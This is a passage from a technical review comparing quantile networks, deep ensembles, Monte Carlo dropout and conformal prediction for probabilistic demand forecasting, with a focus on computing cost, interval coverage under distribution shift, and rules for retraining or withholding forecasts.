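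A single experiment is much less reliable than an average over many. On simulated data with 50 training examples, dropout's average CRPS over 50 repetitions was 0.192 and the ensemble's was 0.206, and each varied by about 0.016 from one training sample to the next. Dropout was clearly better on average, but Zhan and colleagues estimate only a 72% probability that it would come out ahead in one new experiment. These numbers don't carry over to a demand series with years of data, because the study used small datasets of independent examples. Forecasters still face the same problem, since they usually have only one history to train on. Moving the split between training and test data through several years gives them at least a few different training samples.

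### What each method costs

The table compares each method's computing requirements with those of one ordinary point forecaster. $M$ is the number of networks in the ensemble and $T$ the number of dropout passes.

| Method | Training | Each forecast | Memory | Changes to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile head | 1 run | 1 pass | 1 network and a few extra outputs | New output layer and loss |
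| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs, which can be parallel | $M$ passes | $M$ networks | Variance head and loss, a loop over seeds, and a step to combine forecasts |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run, plus tuning of the rate | $T$ passes | 1 network | Dropout left on, a noise term, and a step to combine forecasts |
| Split conformal prediction, added to any of these | No extra run, but some data held back | One addition and one subtraction | A list of past errors | A few lines after training |

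Schweizer and colleagues describe dropout as adding little computation, which is true of training, but each forecast takes three times as much computation with 30 dropout passes as with ten networks. Wu and colleagues rate the relative computation at 1 for both dropout and quantile regression and 25 for the bootstrap, though this holds only for training. They also count another run for each extra nominal level in quantile regression. These runs are unnecessary if one network has enough outputs to return all the levels together.

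Measured training times are scarce and seldom comparable. For networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) gives about 2.6 hours for one dropout network and about 10 hours for an ensemble of ten. The ensemble ran on a much faster chip, so the difference would be larger on the same chip. Software can matter as much as the method. Conformal prediction itself needs hardly any memory, but the versions in *Beyond Point Forecasts* ran out of memory on the 963 traffic sensors and had to be left out.

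For a forecaster of ordinary size, training an ensemble often takes little computation compared with tuning. Lebedev and colleagues' search took 600 training runs for each type of network, while the final ensemble took ten. One of their networks would occupy about 5 megabytes, and ten about 50. The extra computation and storage become a serious burden when the network is very large or when the developer wants to refit it every day, as Lebedev and colleagues did with their linear models. Refitting ten networks daily takes 3,650 training runs a year.

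## Testing the methods under distribution shift

In an ordinary test period, adding a noise term, reducing overfitting and recalibrating correct most under-coverage. These fixes may not be enough in a record heatwave or a lockdown, because the errors used to set the interval widths come from conditions that no longer hold. The intervals then have to widen automatically, and they do so for a different reason in each of the three methods.

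### What widens the intervals

A quantile head predicts the spread of outcomes that followed similar inputs in the training period. On unfamiliar inputs, its prediction intervals can narrow as easily as widen.

An ensemble's intervals widen when its members disagree. Networks built from ReLU units extrapolate roughly in straight lines beyond the training range, so members with different slopes move apart. Suppose five members agree at 37°C, the hottest temperature in training, and predict that each further degree adds 100, 105, 110, 115 or 120 megawatts. At 42°C, their forecasts have a standard deviation of 35 megawatts. If demand actually stops rising at 37°C because every air conditioner is already running, the average forecast is 550 megawatts too high. If the noise has a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, the total standard deviation is 302, and the nominal 90% interval covers about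 43% of outcomes. The interval barely widens because the five slopes are similar, even though all of them are too steep.

Forecasts from different dropout passes spread further apart when individual units contribute more to the output. In a ReLU network, extreme inputs often make these contributions large, so dropout intervals tend to widen in a heatwave. But they also widen on familiar evenings when the contributions are large, even though the forecast may be accurate. An unfamiliar combination of moderate inputs, such as a mild day in midwinter, may not widen the intervals at all.

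None of the three methods responds directly to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes how load-forecasting models became inaccurate during the 2020 lockdown. These models rely on the calendar and the weather, which the lockdown did not change. Such a change can affect a network's inputs only if they include past demand. The input window may then contain a combination rarely seen in training, such as low demand on a cold working day, and ensemble members may start to disagree. However, a network that relies mostly on yesterday's demand may follow the new level without any extra spread.

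### A load that moved to a new level

A quantile forecaster's inputs can matter a lot when the level of a series changes. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) forecast the power use of a computing cluster with 448 graphics processors. In mid-May 2021, the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to about 350. The training period ran from March to June, so about 61% of it came before the rise. The test period, August and September, was entirely at the higher level.

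They compared a convolutional network with boosted trees trained on the pinball loss. The network has a quantile head and applies the same small filters along the last 24 hours of every input, while the trees receive only current values and summaries of recent ones. The table shows nominal 90% intervals for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. Recalibration here means shifting each quantile by the matching quantile of errors from the last 14 days and from similar workloads.

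| Forecaster | Coverage | Lowest of four workload groups | Interval score (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, with margins from training errors | 85.7% | 50.7% | 22.0 |
| Boosted trees | 63.4% | 57.3% | 25.9 |
| Boosted trees, recalibrated | 87.3% | 82.2% | 20.7 |
| Quantile network | 87.6% | 84.3% | 18.6 |
| Quantile network, recalibrated | 87.8% | 83.1% | 20.2 |

The trees' intervals had a mean width of 5.4 kilowatts, half the network's 10.9. Yao and colleagues suggest that the trees learned their spread from the training period, when the level was lower, while the network's input window included the current level. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the trees also received the share of processors in use. In addition, the simplest forecaster, which repeats the last value, took its margins from the same training period and still covered 85.7%, with about the same mean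 absolute error as the trees. Overfitting, which makes quantile models' intervals too narrow even without a shift, would account for much of the remaining gap.

The network's training data also included six weeks at the higher level. Its good coverage therefore shows that a quantile head can estimate the right spread for a regime in its training data, which is easier than estimating it for a new one.

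### Two synthetic series

Schweizer and colleagues designed two tests, one for each kind of uncertainty. Both series are sine waves with one cycle per day and a value every five minutes, and the task is to forecast the next value from the previous three. They compared a dropout network with a quantile network that outputs 99 percentiles, recalibrated both with conformal prediction, and scored the intervals on 216 test values with their modified Winkler score. The calibration set was fixed, so the intervals could not adjust to errors in the test period.

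In the first series, noise is largest at the peaks and troughs of the wave and smallest where it crosses zero. Recalibrated quantile regression had the best intervals, scoring about 0.60, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for a constant margin. The width of the dropout intervals also varied, but with the network's sensitivity to its inputs rather than with the noise.

This experiment tests changing noise within a stable pattern, so it involves little or no distribution shift. The paper describes the series as noisy throughout in one passage and noisy only in the test period in another. The first description is more plausible, because a quantile network can learn where noise is large only if its training outcomes are noisy.

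The second series has no noise. Its last tenth adds two waves absent from the training data, one with 15% of the original amplitude and six cycles a day, and one with half the original amplitude and a period of 33 days. The slow wave changes by less than a tenth of the original amplitude within the test day, so it acts mainly as a shift in level. The point forecasts still followed the new pattern reasonably well because the forecast horizon is only five minutes.

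The spread of dropout's predictions grew in the test period, so calibration scores that use this spread widened its intervals and improved coverage. The best dropout version scored 0.23. A constant margin was too small because it was based on errors from the old pattern. No version of quantile regression reached acceptable coverage, and all scored much worse than dropout.

The result illustrates the mechanism clearly, but the test's design made it likely. Without noise in the training outcomes, the pinball loss is smallest when all 99 percentiles coincide, so a well-trained quantile network has almost no spread to rescale. A dropout network trained on the same data still has some spread, because switching off units always changes the forecast a little. Real demand data always contain noise, so a quantile network trained on them would start with intervals of some width. Schweizer and colleagues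 call the series an extreme stress test and did not report results for a deep ensemble on it.

### Six real datasets

The same study then tested the methods on the last 10% of each of 130 real series. This time the calibration set was a sliding window, updated with each new outcome. The study also added ensembles of 15 networks to the comparison and used several kinds of calibration score to set the interval widths. The table shows results for LSTM networks with one of these scores, which measures how far an outcome lies from its ten nearest draws. Each cell gives the average coverage of nominal 90% intervals, followed by the modified Winkler score divided by the range of the test outcomes.

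| Dataset | Series | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition, weekly | 21 | 83%, 0.59 | 89%, 0.50 | 88%, 0.41 |
| M4 competition, daily | 27 | 90%, 0.34 | 93%, 0.29 | 89%, 0.33 |
| Economic indicators, monthly | 20 | 93%, 0.82 | 88%, 0.58 | 91%, 0.72 |
| Pedestrian counts, daily | 22 | 88%, 0.89 | 90%, 0.81 | 82%, 1.24 |
| Solar output, two-hourly | 22 | 89%, 0.67 | 90%, 0.53 | 91%, 0.36 |
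| Wind output, hourly | 18 | 88%, 0.63 | 86%, 0.68 | 88%, 0.49 |

Quantile regression clearly led on solar and wind output, where many values are close to zero and none can be negative. On the weekly M4 series, its lead depended on the calibration score. With the ordinary CQR correction, its score rose from 0.41 to 0.64, which is worse than both dropout and the ensemble.

The pedestrian counts contain the clearest real shift, because their test period includes part of the COVID-19 pandemic. A constant margin covered 80% to 84% of outcomes, depending on the network design. Quantile regression covered 81% or 82% with the calibration scores that use its spread. Deep and bootstrap ensembles did better, averaging 88% to 91% when the calibration score divided by the members' spread or used the distance to the nearest draws.

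That recovery in coverage required wide intervals. An interval from the lowest to the highest count in the test period would score 1, since its width equals the range and it never misses. Nobody could issue that interval in advance, but it contains no information about any particular day. The ensembles with good coverage scored between 0.80 and 1.23, and quantile regression scored 1.24, worse than the uninformative interval. Schweizer and colleagues conclude that no pairing of method and calibration score can fully repair the intervals if the point forecast can't adapt to the new conditions. The averages cover whole test periods of 100 to 400 days, so coverage in the worst weeks may have been much lower. Quantile regression's score had a standard deviation of 1.25 across the 22 series, against 0.27 for the ensemble in the table, so a few very bad series may account for much of the gap.

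Several choices limit what these results say about the methods in general:

- The forecasts reach one step ahead and use only the last three values. For daily pedestrian counts, this leaves out the same weekday a week earlier.
- The dropout and ensemble networks minimised the mean squared error and had no variance head, so their draws lack a noise term. Recalibration corrects their average width but can't tell them when the noise is large, which probably helped quantile regression on solar and wind.
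- Dropout supplied 100 draws and the ensembles only 15. The ten nearest of 15 draws are most of the ensemble, so that score is a crude measure for them.
- Quantile regression ran only on the LSTM, while the other methods ran on three designs.
- Of 30 series drawn from each collection, the study discarded those on which at least two models had unacceptable point forecasts in the test period. This removes some of the very cases in which a shift breaks a forecaster.

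### Seven engineering datasets under increasing shift

Lawal and colleagues gave their dropout networks and ensembles a noise term, which makes the comparison fairer. They tested 12 methods with nominal 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, at three levels of shift. At the first level, training and test examples are random samples from the same conditions. Under "soft shift", both cover the full range of conditions, but the test examples are concentrated at one end. Under "hard shift", the test examples come from conditions that are rare or absent in the training data. For example, a model of a power plant's output trains on the coolest 75% of hours and predicts output during the hottest 25%.

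The table gives averages over the seven datasets for five of the methods. Widths and root mean square errors are fractions of each dataset's range. The Gaussian process in the last row models smooth functions, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift | Error, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
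| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| CQR with boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.21 |

Eleven of the 12 methods always return an interval, and their coverage under hard shift ranged from 40% to 75%. Dropout covered slightly more than the ensemble with narrower intervals, because its point predictions were more accurate. This is weak evidence for preferring dropout. Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods by interval score on each dataset and found no statistically detectable difference in average rank (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test could detect only large, consistent differences, so the methods may still differ.

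Outside the training range, performance depended more on how well the model matched the physics than on the type of interval. In one dataset, heating demand rises with the share of glass in a building's walls. Models trained on shares up to 25% were tested at 40%, where the average demand was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, because a tree returns a constant beyond its last split. Their intervals covered at most 4% of outcomes in this test, with or without conformal recalibration.

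Two of the three quantile methods in the study are tree-based, as is CQR, so their failures are weak evidence about how a neural quantile head would perform. The one quantile network is not tree-based, but its intervals still covered only 46% of the true values on average.

**Ensemble intervals were generally wider where errors were larger, but they were too narrow overall.** Under hard shift, the rank correlation between interval width and error size had a median of 0.65 across datasets, where 1 would mean that wider intervals always came with larger errors. A correlation this high is compatible with only 60% coverage. Suppose the predicted standard deviations for three groups of inputs are 1, 2 and 4, but the errors have standard deviations of 3, 6 and 12. The groups are in the right order, yet nominal 95% intervals cover only about 49% of outcomes in each. Tripling every width would restore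 95% coverage in all three.

A developer has to estimate that correction factor from errors in the new conditions, because the predicted and actual errors may match perfectly in the old data. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether such a correction works. In the time-series tests by Blørstad and colleagues, errors generally grew with the predicted uncertainty for both ensembles and dropout. For a single network with a variance head, the relation was reversed on the temperature series, so discarding its least certain forecasts would have raised the average error.

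The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relation between input and outcome changed. The second kind of change is still risky because it is harder to detect. One of the two datasets with this kind of change comes from a street in Italy, where a low-cost sensor estimated carbon monoxide. The models were trained on data up to the end of November 2004 and then run on data from the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the training range. Yet the deep ensemble, which had covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours before December, covered only 77% to 84% in each month from December to March.

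Tuning on data from before the shift didn't help under hard shift. Settings that improved the interval score on validation data also tended to improve it under no shift and soft shift, with rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40, but the correlation under hard shift was only 0.04. Forecasters therefore can't use validation data from before a regime change to find the dropout rate or network size that will work best after it.

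None of the seven tasks involves forecasting a series over several horizons, and most of the data have no time order, so the exact coverages don't carry over to demand forecasting. The methods failed because past errors contain no information about errors in conditions that have never occurred, and this is also true in demand forecasting.

### How robust are ensembles?

Many papers describe deep ensembles as the most robust of these methods under shift. That belief comes largely from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They compared ensembles of ten networks, dropout and several other methods on images, text and online advertising, and made the test data progressively less like the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths.

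All the study's tasks are classification, where networks output a probability for each class, so it measured neither the coverage nor the width of prediction intervals. On photographs, every method lost accuracy and calibration as the distortion increased, and ensembles lost the least. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On handwritten digits, though, a Bayesian method was the most robust. On advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical inputs had been replaced at random.

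Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which uses held-out data to adjust a classifier's confidence, much as conformal prediction uses it to adjust interval widths. Temperature scaling worked well without shift but fell behind ensembles and dropout as shift increased. On the advertising data, it was worse than no adjustment.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested 90% prediction intervals for numerical outcomes. They used networks to estimate quantities from images, such as the volume of a heart chamber or the number of cells under a microscope, and recalibrated every method on held-out data from the original conditions. Without shift, the intervals from all five standard methods covered close to 90% of outcomes. No method reached 90% on any of the six real datasets with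 shift, and coverage on some was between 55% and 80%. Ensembles performed best overall.

In a synthetic dataset, training images contained 50 to 150 cells and test images contained 1 to 200. Prediction intervals from an ensemble with variance heads contained the true count for only about 59% of the test images. If the test counts were spread evenly, about half of them fell within the training range. Assuming 90% coverage for those images, coverage for the rest would be about 27%.

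The later evidence supports a weaker claim than the common one. Ensembles often degrade less than other methods, as they did on images and on pedestrian counts, but the advantage isn't consistent, and Lawal and colleagues did not detect it. Even where ensembles do best, their intervals can miss the true value several times as often as the nominal level implies. None of these studies compares ensembles, dropout and quantile heads on multi-step forecasts across a known regime change, with a noise term included for ensembles and dropout. A forecaster who needs that comparison would have to run it on their own series.

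### A test with a known regime change

The best test period begins with a change whose date and cause are known, such as a lockdown, a new tariff or the opening of a large factory. All training, validation and calibration data should come from before that date, and the test should continue well after the event ends. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the electricity use of a building complex in central Melbourne shifted in the first lockdown and didn't fully return to its old pattern when restrictions ended.

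If the history contains no such event, a developer can hold out the most extreme conditions instead, for example by removing every day above 33°C from training and testing on those days. This tests only extrapolation, so a forecaster can pass and still fail when customers change their behaviour. If one model serves many series, the developer should also keep some series entirely out of training and calibration. Lawal and colleagues found that calibrating on random jet-engine measurements instead of whole engines cut coverage on new engines by two to six percentage points, even without shift.

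Each method should run once with everything frozen and once with the updates planned for real use. The frozen run shows whether the intervals widen on their own, and the updated run shows how quickly recalibration corrects them. At the data centre, updates raised the boosted trees' coverage by 24 points, but they raised the quantile network's by only 0.2 points while making its intervals 16% wider. Repeating the test with training data that end two, four and eight weeks after the change shows how much new data a refit needs.

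Plotting coverage, width and error together helps identify the fault. Averaging coverage over a week of hourly forecasts is a reasonable start. For 90% intervals, the standard error of this average is 2.3 percentage points if misses are independent, and about 7 if they cluster as in the earlier example, where the hour-to-hour correlation was 0.8. With that clustering, a single week at 80% coverage is unremarkable, but four in a row are strong evidence of a fault.

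The ratio of mean width to mean absolute error often reacts sooner, because it uses the size of every error instead of only counting misses. For correct 90% intervals and normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{\bar{W}}{\mathrm{MAE}} = \frac{2 \times 1.645\,\sigma}{0.798\,\sigma} \approx 4.1$$

If errors double and the width stays the same, the ratio falls to about 2.1 and coverage to 59%. At the data centre, the ratio was 4.0 for the quantile network and 1.9 for the boosted trees, which is consistent with their coverages of 88% and 63%. If errors aren't normally distributed, well-calibrated intervals have a different ratio, so the developer should take the reference value from the validation period. If the rank correlation between width and error stays high while coverage falls, rescaling the intervals on new errors may be enough. If the correlation is near zero, the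 method no longer identifies the risky hours, and a common factor will only widen every interval.

The report should also give coverage for the worst of a few groups chosen in advance, including one for the first weeks after the change. Under soft shift, Lawal and colleagues measured coverage of 91% on average and 81% in the worst group for the deep ensemble, and 93% on average and 85% in the worst group for dropout. At the data centre, the forecaster that repeats the last value had 85.7% coverage overall and 50.7% in its worst workload group. That group was probably the maintenance periods, when the cluster is nearly empty and the last value does not help predict the restart. Only about 3% of forecasts start in such periods, so even a complete failure there would hardly lower the average.

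### When to retrain and when to withhold a forecast

A developer should write the rule before the test, because after a failure it is easy to find a threshold that would have caught it. For hourly demand with 90% intervals, it might read:

1. If the weekly mean absolute error exceeds every value from the validation year, recalibrate on the latest two weeks and check the inputs for faults.
2. If this continues for a second week, or if four-week coverage is below 80%, retrain or fine-tune the network with data from after the change.
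3. If an important input lies outside its training range, or the ensemble's variance exceeds 99% of its validation values, withhold the interval and use a fallback.

The first condition uses point errors because they are easy to compute and can warn of lost coverage. Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between growth in point error and loss of coverage across methods and datasets. The thresholds in the rule are starting points, and a utility with costly shortfalls would choose stricter ones.

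Retraining needs outcomes from the new conditions, and few are available at first. Obst and colleagues reduced forecast errors significantly during the French lockdown by fine-tuning existing models and by updating their coefficients after each new observation. They also used data from the lockdown in Italy to anticipate how French demand would change. After any refit, the forecast errors used for calibration have to come from the new model and, as far as possible, from the new conditions.

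The third condition is the only one that works before any outcome arrives, but it can't detect a changed relation when the inputs look familiar, as with the Italian sensor. Forecasts that pass may also still be wrong. Gustafsson and colleagues withheld predictions for images that looked unlike the training data, setting the cut-off so that 5% of ordinary images exceeded it. This worked well relative to other methods, but the remaining intervals were overconfident in many cases.

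Weighted conformal prediction makes the decision to withhold part of the calibration. It gives each calibration error a weight $w_j$ according to how common inputs like that one are in the new conditions relative to the old. If too few errors carry most of the weight, no finite margin reaches the required coverage, and the interval becomes infinite. A useful diagnostic is the effective number of errors,

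$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If a calibration set of 100 errors has ten with weight 1 and 90 with weight 0.01, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 12. A 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted errors. In the engineering tests under soft shift, this method withheld 54% of its intervals on a dataset with an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 12, and at most 1% on datasets with an $n_{\text{eff}}$ above 120. Under hard shift, it withheld 85% on average. On a concrete-strength dataset, it produced intervals for only 3% of the test examples, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

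Operators still have to make a decision when an interval is withheld, so the rule has to include a fallback. It could be the full range of demand for that season, or a forecast that an engineer has checked. The test should count how often the rule triggers in an ordinary year, as well as how many days it takes to trigger after the known change. Operators would soon ignore a rule that reacts within two days but also withholds intervals every other week.
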